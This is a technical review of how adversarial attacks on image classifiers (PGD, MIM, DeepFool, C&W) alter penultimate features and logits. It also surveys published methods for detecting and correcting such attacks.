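# Traces of adversarial attacks in a network's final layers, and whether they can be corrected

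## Adversarial attacks and the last layers of a classifier

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a neural network's input that makes the network give a wrong answer. The best-studied case is image classification, where a network assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first noticed in 2013 that such networks are easy to fool with a slight change to the picture, often one too small for a person to see. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) later showed that changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel could make a photograph classifier fail.

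Many early defences either trained a more robust network or tried to clean up the image. A smaller line of work instead works with the last few numbers that the network computes before it assigns a label. An attack has to change those numbers to change the label. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, June 2019) reports that this change is regular enough to recognise and that a defender can undo it, but that a network has to learn the correction because people will struggle to write it down as a rule.

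### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for greyscale and three for colour. Researchers usually scale each value to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this field, has 150,528 values. Below, x stands for the whole list.

The classifier passes the image x through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a table of learned weights and then applies a simple non-linear function. The stack reduces the image to a single vector, which *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) writes as φ(x). The entries of this vector are the *penultimate features*, and ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 of them.

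The last layer turns the features into one score per class. For each class k it holds a weight vector w_k, and the score is

z_k = ⟨w_k, φ(x)⟩

which means: multiply each feature by its weight for class k, then add up the products. (Most networks also add a constant for each class.) The scores z_k are the *logits*. A function called softmax then converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The network's answer is the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability.

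If a network with three classes outputs logits of 5, 3 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding 10 to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The difference between two classes' logits is their *log-odds*. Here the log-odds of the first class against the second are 2, so the first is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Since the last layer is linear, the log-odds of class j against class k equal ⟨w_j − w_k, φ(x)⟩ (plus a constant, if the layer has one). Only one direction in feature space, w_j − w_k, therefore affects the relative probability of the two classes.

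Papers sometimes blur the distinction between penultimate features and logits. Li and colleagues work with logits alone but call them the "final feature vector", while other papers keep the word "features" for φ(x). Each logit belongs to a named class, such as "manhole cover", whereas a single penultimate feature need not correspond to anything a person could name. The network computes the logits from the features, so they cannot contain information that the features lack, and they usually contain less. When 2,048 features become 1,000 logits, for example, many different feature vectors produce exactly the same logits. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. A trace of an attack that is visible in the features could therefore be lost when the network computes the logits, or later when softmax converts them to probabilities.

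Logits also have no spatial layout, as Li and colleagues point out. A defender who has the image can smooth or filter it, assuming that neighbouring pixels tend to look alike. With only a list of class scores, the defender has to rely on regularities in how the classes relate to one another.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input x* = x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where x is a clean input and δ is a small change the attacker chose. Some papers count x* as wrong if its label differs from the true one, others if it differs from the label the network gave x. The two definitions agree whenever the network classified x correctly.

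An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack has to produce a specific wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and they tend to need a larger change to the input when the network initially gives the chosen label little probability.

Two measures of the size of δ are standard. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value. Li and colleagues allow an ℓ∞ size of 16/255 in two of their four attacks, so every brightness value in the image may change at once, each by up to 16 of the 255 steps that a screen can show. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 150,528 values change by the full 16/255, the ℓ2 size is about 24. A change of the same ℓ2 size could instead turn roughly 200 pixels from black to white, which anyone would notice, so a limit in one measure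 has no exact equivalent in the other. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

The limit also matters when comparing papers. Roth and colleagues also attack photographs from the large ImageNet collection, but with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, an eighth of what Li and colleagues allow. Roth and colleagues chose the smallest limit at which almost every attack succeeded. The two papers therefore report defence rates against changes of different sizes.

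### What four common attacks optimise

The attacks most relevant here all use gradients. A gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower some quantity that the network computes. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, but an attacker leaves the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image. Attackers often use the gradient of the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, which grows as that probability shrinks.

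**PGD**, or projected gradient descent, searches for the highest loss it can reach within an ℓ∞ limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that starts from a random point within the limit, then repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls any value that has gone past the limit back inside. Nothing in the objective stops the attack once the label has flipped.

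**MIM**, the momentum iterative method, has the same objective under the same kind of limit. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) replaced the gradient at each step with a running total of the gradients so far, which steadies the update direction. They aimed to create adversarial examples that also fool networks other than the one under attack.

**DeepFool** (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. It treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates the smallest ℓ2 change that would reach the nearest class boundary, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure that the image crosses the boundary.

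**C&W**, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises the sum of the size of the change, here measured in ℓ2, and a penalty computed directly from the logits. In the targeted version, the penalty is the highest other logit minus the target's logit, and it stops falling once the target leads by a margin κ. Li and colleagues used κ = 0, which gives the attacker no benefit from a more confident mistake. A larger κ favours examples that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

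These aims should leave different traces in the logits. PGD and MIM can keep raising the loss well after the label has changed, so they should shift the logits a lot. DeepFool, and C&W with κ = 0, look for a change just big enough to change the label, which should leave the winning and losing logits close together. A test for extreme scores might therefore catch PGD and miss DeepFool, and a test for near-ties might do the reverse.

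### Detecting an attack and correcting it

*Detection* means deciding whether someone has attacked an input. *Correction*, which some papers call rectification, means recovering the class the input had before the attack. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, illustrate the difference with a self-driving car. Suppose an attacker has altered a stop sign. If a detector notices the attack and discards the image, detection has succeeded, but the car still drives through the junction because it has received no instruction to stop. Braking at every detected attack is no better, since the altered sign might have been a speed limit sign, and the car would then stop in moving traffic.

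Rejecting an adversarial input is enough for many tasks. A system that checks faces at a door can turn the visitor away or ask for another photograph. Correction matters when a system has to act on the input it has.

Correction methods also differ in whether they rely on a detector. Morimoto and colleagues assume that a separate detector has already identified the attacked inputs, and their method corrects only those. Li and colleagues apply their corrector to every input and train it to leave clean ones unchanged. Clean inputs can be mislabeled either way, because the first method will change the label of a clean image that the detector wrongly flags, and the second can change labels that were already right. Evaluations of a corrector should therefore report its accuracy on attacked and clean inputs separately.

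### How to score a detector

A detector typically computes a number for each input and flags the input if the number exceeds a threshold. Its *true positive rate* is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of clean inputs that it flags. *RAID* (2020), a paper on a detector for adversarial images, uses these standard definitions. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so it is hard to judge a detector from either rate alone.

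The *AUROC* measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) gives a more useful interpretation, the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

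AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) argues for also reporting results at fixed false positive rates, which show what a user gives up on clean inputs in exchange for protection. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 images, 100 are attacks. A detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 99 of the attacks and 4,995 clean images, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same detector would raise only about 100 false alarms. Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can differ by that much at the threshold someone uses.

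### What the attacker knows

All of these rates depend on what the attacker knows. An *uninformed* attacker targets only the classifier and does not know that a detector or corrector is also in use. An *informed* attacker also knows about the defence and can search for a change to the input that defeats both. Many papers call informed attacks "adaptive".

A white-box attacker has full access to the network, including its weights, and a black-box attacker does not. These older terms do not specify whether the attacker also knows about the defense. For Li and colleagues, "white-box" implies knowledge of the defender as well. Roth and colleagues use it for an attacker with access to the classifier, and test a "defense-aware" attacker separately. Readers therefore have to check whether a claim of success against "white-box attacks" refers to a fairly weak attacker or a very strong one.

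*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a checklist for people who test defences. It recommends that they state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. As in computer security, a defence that works only while it is secret fails once somebody finds out about it. Results against uninformed attackers still have scientific value because they can show that a trace exists, but they cannot show that it will survive an attacker who wants to remove it.

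### The claim in three premises

The argument of Li and colleagues breaks into three premises, which can stand or fall separately:

1. Attacks leave traces in the last layer. The logits of attacked images differ statistically from those of clean images.
2. Hand-written rules cannot make good use of these traces. In the paper's words, it is "difficult to make rules to detect and eliminate such impacts".
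3. A network can learn the correction from examples. Given the logits of clean and attacked images, it can learn to output the original class.

Whether traces exist is the easiest of these to test, though a difference between averages over thousands of images is much weaker than one that identifies a single attacked image.

The case against hand-written rules is harder to assess. A *hand-written rule* here is any test or repair whose form a person chose, even if its thresholds come from data. Li and colleagues think a few fixed rules are unlikely to be enough because there are 1,000 logits, and perhaps more in future networks. That is a reason for doubt, but it is not a test of any particular rule. Much also depends on what information a rule can use. The basic test by Roth and colleagues, which came out a few months earlier, is a rule that adds random noise to the image and measures how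 the log-odds change. It needs the image and several passes through the network, whereas Li and colleagues allow themselves only a single list of logits. Rules could fail when limited to that list but do well when they can also use the image and more passes.

Li and colleagues built a corrector with two layers and 10,000 hidden units, and trained it on attacks aimed only at the classifier. Success in that setting would show that the original class can be recovered from the logits for attacks like those in the training data. It would not show whether the corrector works against unfamiliar attacks or against an attacker who has studied it.

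## How an attack changes the features and logits

An attack has to change the logits to change the label, but that change alone is not enough to count as a trace. If an attacked picture of a dog produced exactly the same logits as an ordinary picture of a cat, nobody could tell the two apart by their logits. The first premise therefore requires that attacks push the features or logits into states that clean images rarely produce.

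Roth and colleagues work out what the most efficient attack would do to the penultimate-layer features. Real attacks differ from it because they can only change the features by changing pixels, and many continue after the label has changed. Both differences can leave traces.

### The shortest route to another label

Suppose a clean image belongs to class y and the attacker wants the network to answer z. Since the last layer is linear, an attack that moves the features by Δφ changes the log-odds of z against y by

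⟨w_z − w_y, Δφ⟩.

Any change Δφ in the features is the sum of a part parallel to w_z − w_y and a part orthogonal to it. The orthogonal part doesn't affect the log-odds, so an attacker can drop it and get the same change in log-odds with a shorter Δφ. Roth and colleagues conclude that an optimal attack on the features has the form Δφ = α(w_z − w_y), where α ≥ 0 sets the size of the attack. Their proof assumes that dropping the orthogonal part never breaks the limit on the attack. This holds when the limit is on the length of Δφ, but it may not hold when the limit is on changes to the pixels.

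For example, suppose a toy network has two features and three classes, with weight vectors w_A = (1, 0), w_B = (0, 1) and w_C = (−1, −1). A clean image of class A with features (2, 1) has logits of 2 for A, 1 for B and −2 − 1 = −3 for C. The most efficient direction towards B is w_B − w_A = (−1, 1).

| α | Features | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 |
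| 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 6 | (−4, 7) | −4 | 7 | −3 |

A and B tie at α = 0.5, after a move of length 0.71. Lowering only the first feature would also produce a tie, at (1, 1), but would require a move of length 1.

At α = 1 the network predicts B, and the true class A is second, so a defender who guessed that the runner-up was the original class would be right. At α = 6 the same guess gives C, because A has dropped to last place (A and C swap places at α = 5). The original class's rank can therefore change with the strength of the attack, even when its direction stays the same.

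The light push might also leave no trace. A clean image of class B that looks a little like A could easily have the features (1, 2), so no test on the features could separate it from the attacked image. The heavy push is easier to spot, but only if clean images of B rarely have features like (−4, 7).

### What the gradient does

Attackers do not usually compute w_z − w_y and aim for it. They follow the gradient of a loss, which leads nearly the same way. For an attack that targets class z, the loss is the negative logarithm of z's probability, and its gradient with respect to the features is

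p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2 + … + p_K w_K − w_z,

where p_k is the probability that the network currently gives to class k and K is the number of classes. While the network is still confident in y, p_y is close to 1 and the sum is close to w_y. The gradient is then roughly w_y − w_z. The attacker lowers the loss by moving against it, which means moving along w_z − w_y.

An untargeted attack raises the loss of the true class instead. It moves the features along a weighted sum of the differences w_k − w_y, one for each wrong class k. Each difference is weighted by the probability of its class, so the most likely wrong class has the most influence. In the toy example the clean probabilities are 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005, so the weighted sum is about (−0.277, 0.263), which is within two degrees of the direction (−1, 1).

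So far the attacker has been moving the features directly, which nobody outside the network can do. The real attack changes pixels, and the features follow. For small changes, a table called the Jacobian, J, describes how: it lists how much each feature changes when each pixel value changes. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixels is the gradient for the features multiplied by Jᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The attacker's step in pixels is thus proportional to Jᵀ(w_z − w_y). When the network processes the changed image, the features move by roughly

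J Jᵀ(w_z − w_y),

which generally points somewhat to the side of w_z − w_y. It cannot point backwards, since its inner product with w_z − w_y equals the squared length of Jᵀ(w_z − w_y). Roth and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind brings the features closer to where the attacker wants them, as long as it moves them at least partly in the right direction.

Three other things make the real move differ further from the expected one. J changes with the image, so a gradient is accurate only near the image where it was computed. PGD with an ℓ∞ limit keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Some feature vectors are also unreachable. ResNet-50's penultimate features are averages of values that cannot fall below zero, so no image could produce a feature of −4.

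These sideways movements do little to change the log-odds of y and z, but they matter for detection because nothing in the attacker's objective keeps them similar to the variation among clean images. An attack through the pixels is much less likely than a perfect attack on the features to land on a point that an ordinary image of class z might occupy.

### How far the features move

Roth and colleagues measured how far and in what direction an attack moves the penultimate features. Their default test used PGD on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They changed each image in the direction the attack had found and, for comparison, in random directions by about the same distance in pixel space. The attack moved the features significantly further than the random changes did.

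The attack also moved the features much more than random noise did along the weight difference between the true class and the wrong one. This was so even though the comparison favoured the noise, because Roth and colleagues took each random direction's largest alignment with any weight difference. The attack's effect on the features therefore comes from its direction, not just its size.

The attacked images' pixels had barely changed, however. With changes of up to 8/255, an attacked image was on average only about 0.075 times as far from its original as from the nearest other image in the dataset. This combination makes possible the noise test of Roth and colleagues, which relies on the tendency of added noise to shift an attacked image's log-odds back towards its original class.

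In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied where the features end up after an attack. They trained two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 well past the point of zero training error. At that stage, the features of the training images cluster tightly around one mean per class, and each mean (measured from the overall average) lines up with the weight vector of its class, a pattern called *neural collapse*. Moving from the mean of class y to the mean of class z is then almost the same as moving in the direction w_z − w_y.

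PGD moved the features from the mean of the true class to the neighbourhood of a wrong one. On average, the attacked features that the network assigned to a wrong class pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean features of that class, whereas the means of two different classes are about 96 degrees apart. Random noise of a comparable size barely changed the class clusters.

This result partly supports and partly weakens the first premise. When an attacked image's features land near the mean of a wrong class, they point in much the same direction as those of a clean image of that class, so comparing directions with the class means would do little to expose the attack. But the attacked features scattered more widely than clean ones, and their average length varied between classes, while that of clean features did not. A detector would have to rely on differences like these. The clusters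 were also those of training images, and neural collapse is much weaker on images outside the training set.

### How the logits shift

Li and colleagues looked for a trace of the attack in the mean of an image's logits. They ran PGD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged each image's 1,000 logits before and after the attack. In most cases the attack raised the mean, by enough that the histograms of the means before and after visibly differ.

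The derivation above does not predict this rise in the mean logit. Moving along w_z − w_y raises one logit and lowers another, and in the toy example the three logits add up to zero at every value of α. A higher mean doesn't help the attacker either, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. The rise is a by-product of the attack, and it depends on how the network's weight vectors overlap and on the sideways movement that occurs because the attacker can change the features only through the pixels.

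The direction of the shift varies between networks, as we might expect if it is a by-product. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) reports a similar comparison on a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in which all three attacks tested lowered the mean logit. The attacks were DeepFool; the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack that moves every pixel once by the full allowance; and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start.

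The average largest logit also fell, from 16.5 on correctly classified digits to 10.8 under BIM, 8.8 under FGSM and 3.4 under DeepFool. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that it may be easier for an attack to lower the other classes' logits than to raise the wrong class's. They did not test this explanation, but the measurements show that attacks do not always raise the mean logit. Both studies found a trace in the mean logit, but a detector that looked for the ImageNet trace on the digit network would have flagged the wrong images.

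### Stopping at the boundary or carrying on

Much of an attack's effect on the logits depends on when it stops. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) divides attacks into fixed-budget ones, such as PGD and MIM, and minimum-norm ones, such as DeepFool and C&W.

The two objectives behave very differently in the toy example. The loss of the true class A is 0.32 for the clean image, 1.32 at α = 1 and 11.0 at α = 6. The label changes at α = 0.5, but the loss keeps rising by about 2 for every further unit of α and has no upper limit. An attack that maximises this loss therefore keeps widening the gap between the winning class and the true one until it reaches its limit on pixel changes or runs out of steps. If a minimum-norm attack could act on the features directly and overshot the boundary by 2%, as DeepFool does in pixels, it would stop at α = 0.51. The logits would then be 1.49, 1.51 and −3, with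 the top two classes almost tied.

An attacker may have good reasons to push an input well past the decision boundary. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) points out that a defender can slightly adjust the decision threshold to defeat an attack that only just crosses the boundary. According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), attacks that aim for high confidence also tend to work better on networks other than the one used to build them, although they need larger changes to the input.

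Roth and colleagues measured how far PGD goes past the decision boundary. They moved in a straight line from each clean image to its attacked version and recorded where the wrong class overtook the true one. This happened 43% of the way along on average, so less than half of the change was enough for the attack to succeed. The attacked images were also farther from the nearest boundary than the clean ones, at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so a defender could not have caught these attacks by looking for images unusually close to a boundary.

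Attacks also leave a strong trace in the network's confidence, but its direction depends on the attack. On a CIFAR-10 network, Aigrain and Detyniecki tested a detector that treats an image as suspicious when the probability of the winning class is low. Against DeepFool it reached an AUROC of 95.0%, and the winning class had an average probability of only 54%. Against BIM the AUROC was 14.4%, far worse than guessing, because the network was more confident about the attacked image than about the clean one in about 86% of random pairs.

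On their digit network, however, the same detector scored 76.0% against BIM, so the network was usually less confident about the attacked digits than the clean ones. An attack that continues after fooling the network leaves a wider gap between the wrong class and the true one than an attack that stops early. That gap may still be no wider than those of clean images, because some networks are extremely confident about clean images.

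Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also found that attacks differ inside the network. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Clean images activated an average of 126 patterns in the last stage of a ResNet-18, just before the penultimate features. PGD raised the average to 351, while single-step FGSM raised it only to 128.

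Gorton and Lewis explain the jump by *superposition*. A network can store more patterns than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images because they activate few patterns at once, but an attacker can weakly activate many unrelated patterns, whose overlaps add up to a large push on the one that matters. Repeated steps would let the attack exploit these overlaps in one layer after another.

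The explanation fits the numbers, but the evidence for it in real networks is indirect because Gorton and Lewis could vary superposition directly only in toy models. An autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations may also simply need more patterns to describe any activations unlike those it was fitted to. In that case, the count would still show that PGD produces unusual activations in the last stage, but not why.

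### Networks trained to resist attacks

All of these traces come from networks trained in the ordinary way, on clean images. Networks that have gone through *adversarial training* are a harder test of whether attacks always leave traces in the last layers. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly anyway. Some attacks still fool these networks, and if attacks always leave traces, these should too.

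Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two kinds of network. They collected activations after each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-50, taking 100 vectors from each of 1,000 images, and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to place similar vectors close together. In the ordinary network, clean and attacked vectors already differed after the first block, and after the fourth they occupied almost entirely separate regions. The attacks had created activation vectors that clean images do not produce, rather than making a dog's activations look like a cat's.

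In the adversarially trained network, the two maps overlapped closely, down to the positions of individual peaks. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that attacks that still succeed on such a network turn one class's activations into another's while staying within the range of clean images. In the toy example, these attacks would end near (1, 2) rather than (−4, 7). Siddiqui and Breuel also conclude that detection methods built for ordinary networks fail on adversarially trained ones.

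That last conclusion goes further than the experiment, which produced maps but did not test detectors. A two-dimensional map can hide differences that exist in 2,048 dimensions. The maps also show activations at single positions in the image, while the penultimate features average over all positions, and small differences at many positions could add up in the average. Many attacks on an adversarially trained network also fail. One such CIFAR-10 network that Roth and colleagues tested still labelled 55.2% of PGD-attacked images correctly. An image whose label has not changed should produce activations much like those of a clean image, so failed attacks may account for part of the overlap.

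Su and colleagues found that after adversarial training, the class means of clean and attacked features pointed in the same direction, although the attacked features were still more spread out. But the comparison used training images, on which the network had learned to resist the attack completely. It therefore shows that adversarial training removes most of the displacement from attacks that fail, but provides little evidence about attacks that succeed.

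Siddiqui and Breuel took an ordinary network, reset some of its layers, and trained those layers on attacked images while keeping the rest fixed. On CIFAR-10, the network became robust only if the retrained layers included the early ones. On ImageNet, the middle layers mattered as well. This suggests that the trace in the last layer begins as a smaller disturbance near the input, which later layers amplify.

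The counts from Gorton and Lewis are consistent with this. PGD raised the number of active patterns only from 36 to 40 after the first layer of their network, but nearly tripled it in the last stage. Su and colleagues found that in early layers of ordinary networks, choosing the nearest class mean still labelled about 40% of attacked images correctly, while the full network got almost none right. If adversarial training stops the disturbance early, later layers have much less to amplify, and a defender has much less to find in the logits.

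*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes a training method that directly reduces the gap between clean and attacked images in *energy*, a score computed from the logits. Logit-based detectors rely on that gap, so making a network more robust in this way could make attacks harder to detect from its logits.

The first premise, that attacks leave traces, therefore holds for the ordinary networks in these studies, but the trace depends on both the attack and the network. The same attack raised the winning probability above that of clean images on one network and lowered it on another. On a single network, PGD nearly tripled the number of active patterns, while FGSM left it almost unchanged. A defender therefore has to measure the trace again whenever the attack or the network changes.

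## How reliably attacks can be detected from features

Clean images of the same class also differ in their features, so a detector has to determine whether an image falls outside that normal range. Some detectors train only on clean images and flag anything unusual. Others also train on attacked images, which helps them detect the kinds of attack they trained on but may limit them to those kinds. Informed attackers have defeated many detectors of both types. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for uninformed attackers.

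### Measuring the distance from clean images

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues proposed an early feature-based detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). It estimates how densely clean images populate the region of feature space where a new image lands. If the network assigns image x to some class, and x_1, …, x_n are clean training images of that class, the *kernel density* score with a Gaussian kernel is

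K(x) = (1/n) Σ_i exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²).

Each clean image contributes 1 if its penultimate features are identical to those of x, and less the farther its features are from them. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. It is 0.37 at a distance of σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ. If an attack makes the network classify a dog as a cat, the detector compares the picture with clean images of cats, and a low score means that few of them have similar features.

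Density can miss an attacked image that stops close to a class boundary, where clean images also occur. Feinman and colleagues therefore added an uncertainty score based on *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. They ran each image through the network several times with different neurons off and measured how much the output varied. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that this score is meant for low-confidence regions where density works poorly. A linear classifier combines the two scores. It needs attacked images to learn how to weigh them, while the density estimate needs only clean ones. Another review, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), objects that the method works only on networks with dropout, which many newer designs have replaced with other techniques.

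The combined detector reached an AUROC of 90% or more in some cases. The clean images in that test included some with random noise, so the detector could not succeed just by noticing altered pixels. Its average on CIFAR-10 was lower, at 85.5%, according to a summary in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019).

Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) took a more compact approach in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Instead of keeping every training image, they summarised each class c by its mean feature vector μ_c and used a covariance matrix Σ to describe how features vary around the means. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* from x to class c is

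d_c(x)² = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Σ⁻¹ gives a displacement less weight in directions where clean images vary more. Without it, the formula would give the ordinary squared distance. The detector flags an image that is far from even its nearest class.

In the toy network from the previous section, suppose clean images of class B have mean features (0, 3), and each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Measured in standard deviations, the squared distance from the mean is 2 for the lightly attacked image at (1, 2) and 32 for the heavily attacked one at (−4, 7). If the clean features follow a Gaussian distribution, 37% of clean B images lie farther out than the light attack, but only about one in nine million lies farther out than the heavy one. Now suppose clean B images have a standard deviation of 3 along (−1, 1), the direction of the attack. The heavy attack's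 squared distance falls to 3.6, and 17% of clean images lie farther out. A large movement in feature space is therefore suspicious only if clean images rarely vary that far in the same direction.

Lee and colleagues measured this distance at several layers and trained a logistic regression on clean and attacked images to combine the measurements. The distance can also be used on its own to detect attacks, without training on attacked images.

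### Learning which features drove the decision

Fidel and colleagues trained a detector on how much each neuron in the penultimate layer contributed to each class score. They measured this with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players according to how much each player adds, on average, to the possible teams they could join. Here the players are the neurons and the winnings are a class score. The researchers' CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-56, has 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each image gets a signature of 640 numbers.

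One detection method is based on the expectation that an attack leaves a mixture of evidence for two classes. In one example, an attack made the network classify a car as a cat. The signatures of clean cars had five distinctive neurons, and the attacked car's signature kept two of them and gained part of the pattern typical of cats. A small neural network trained to separate the signatures of clean and attacked images reached an AUROC of 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on MNIST.

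In a second test, they removed one attack at a time from the training data and tested the detector on that attack alone. The AUROC hardly changed, at 96.5% and 97.3%. This is encouraging, but some of the attacks, such as BIM and PGD, are closely related, so a detector trained without one could learn much of what it needed from the other. Every attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. Untargeted attacks, which can end in whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, might leave weaker traces.

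It is also unclear how much SHAP itself contributes. The signature depends only on the penultimate features and a fixed set of reference images, so it cannot contain any information about the image that the features lack. It may make the relevant pattern easier to learn, but Fidel and colleagues did not test this by training the same detector on the 64 raw features.

### Predicting late layers from early ones

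As described earlier, attacks tend to disturb late layers more than early ones. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, built a detector on this difference, called Layer Regression. It works as follows:

1. Pick a few early or middle layers, take a slice of each one's output, and join the slices into one vector.
2. Train a small network on clean images to predict the penultimate features from that vector.
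3. For a new image, measure the squared error between the predicted and actual penultimate features.
4. Flag the image if the error exceeds a threshold, such as a high percentile of the errors on clean images.

The early layers' outputs for an attacked image are still much like those for the original, so the small network predicts features close to the original ones. The actual features have moved towards another class, so the prediction error is large.

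Mumcu and Yilmaz offer a theorem that an attack always changes the last layer more than the first. This cannot be true of every network when changes are measured in raw units, as they are in the theorem. In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 leaves the network's outputs the same. But an attack would then change the first layer 1,000 times as much, while the output probabilities can never change by more than 1. The detector does not depend on the theorem. Mumcu and Yilmaz also measured changes relative to the size of each layer's output, and found that PGD changed the last layer of a ResNet-50 more than the first.

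Choosing which early layers to use involves a trade-off. The attack barely changes the first layer's features, but a small network has difficulty predicting the penultimate features from them. Prediction is easy from layers near the end, but the attack has already disturbed those layers. On the DeiT transformer, with PGD attacks on CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was 69.7% using the first attention layer, 86.7% using the fifth to seventh, and 56.7% using the last. Mumcu and Yilmaz chose the layers using results like these from attacked images, although the detector trains only on clean ones.

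The tests covered seven attacks on six networks, three convolutional and three transformers. The average AUROC was 98.2% on ImageNet and 97.0% on CIFAR-100. The lowest single result was 84.6%, against the ANDA attack on a vision transformer. Checking an image took 0.4 milliseconds, far less time than with any of the seven defences used for comparison.

All seven attacks, which include BIM and PGD, raise the loss as far as they can within a fixed limit. None is a minimum-norm attack like DeepFool, which should move the features less. The clean test set also included only images that the network had labelled correctly. A deployed detector would also have to handle clean images that the network mislabels, and their features may be harder to predict.

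The margin over the other defences is also less informative than it looks. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the image, had an AUROC of about 1% in several CIFAR-100 tests. This means it ranked almost every clean image as more suspicious than almost every attacked one, so reversing its ranking would have made it a nearly perfect detector. Strongly attacked images can be so far inside the wrong class's region that simplifying them barely changes the network's output.

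### Sharpening the features without attacked examples

In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) tried to make the features easier to test instead of building a new test. Their method, U-CAN, leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches a small auxiliary network to each of several layers. Each auxiliary network compresses its layer's output into a low-dimensional vector, scaled to length 1 so that only its direction matters. It also learns a direction to represent each class.

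Training uses ArcFace, a loss from face recognition. An ordinary classifier rewards a large cos θ, where θ is the angle between an image's vector and the direction of its own class. ArcFace replaces cos θ with cos(θ + m), where m is a fixed margin, so the image has to lie closer to its own class than a correct answer requires. Clean images of each class end up in a tight cluster with wide gaps between classes, and an image that an attack has pushed partway between clusters should stand out.

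The vectors then go to an existing detector. Mizrahi and colleagues tried two, and Deep Neural Rejection (DNR) did better. It trains classifiers at several layers and rejects images when their combined output is inconsistent. The experiments covered CIFAR-10, six ImageNet classes, and a set of 45 kinds of mammal. They tested PGD, C&W and AutoAttack (a standard bundle of attacks) on a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 and a vision transformer, mostly with ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 and 16/255.

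Mizrahi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with *precision*, the share of flagged images that are attacks. When half of the images are attacked, flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7%, which is a more useful baseline than zero. U-CAN raised DNR's average from 78.3% to 90.1%, mostly through gains in settings where plain DNR had failed. On the transformer, DNR scored between 66% and 69%, close to the baseline, and U-CAN raised it above 92%. But U-CAN often lowered the score where DNR already worked well. Against AutoAttack on the ImageNet VGG-16, for instance, the score fell from 98.6% to 80.0% at the larger limit.

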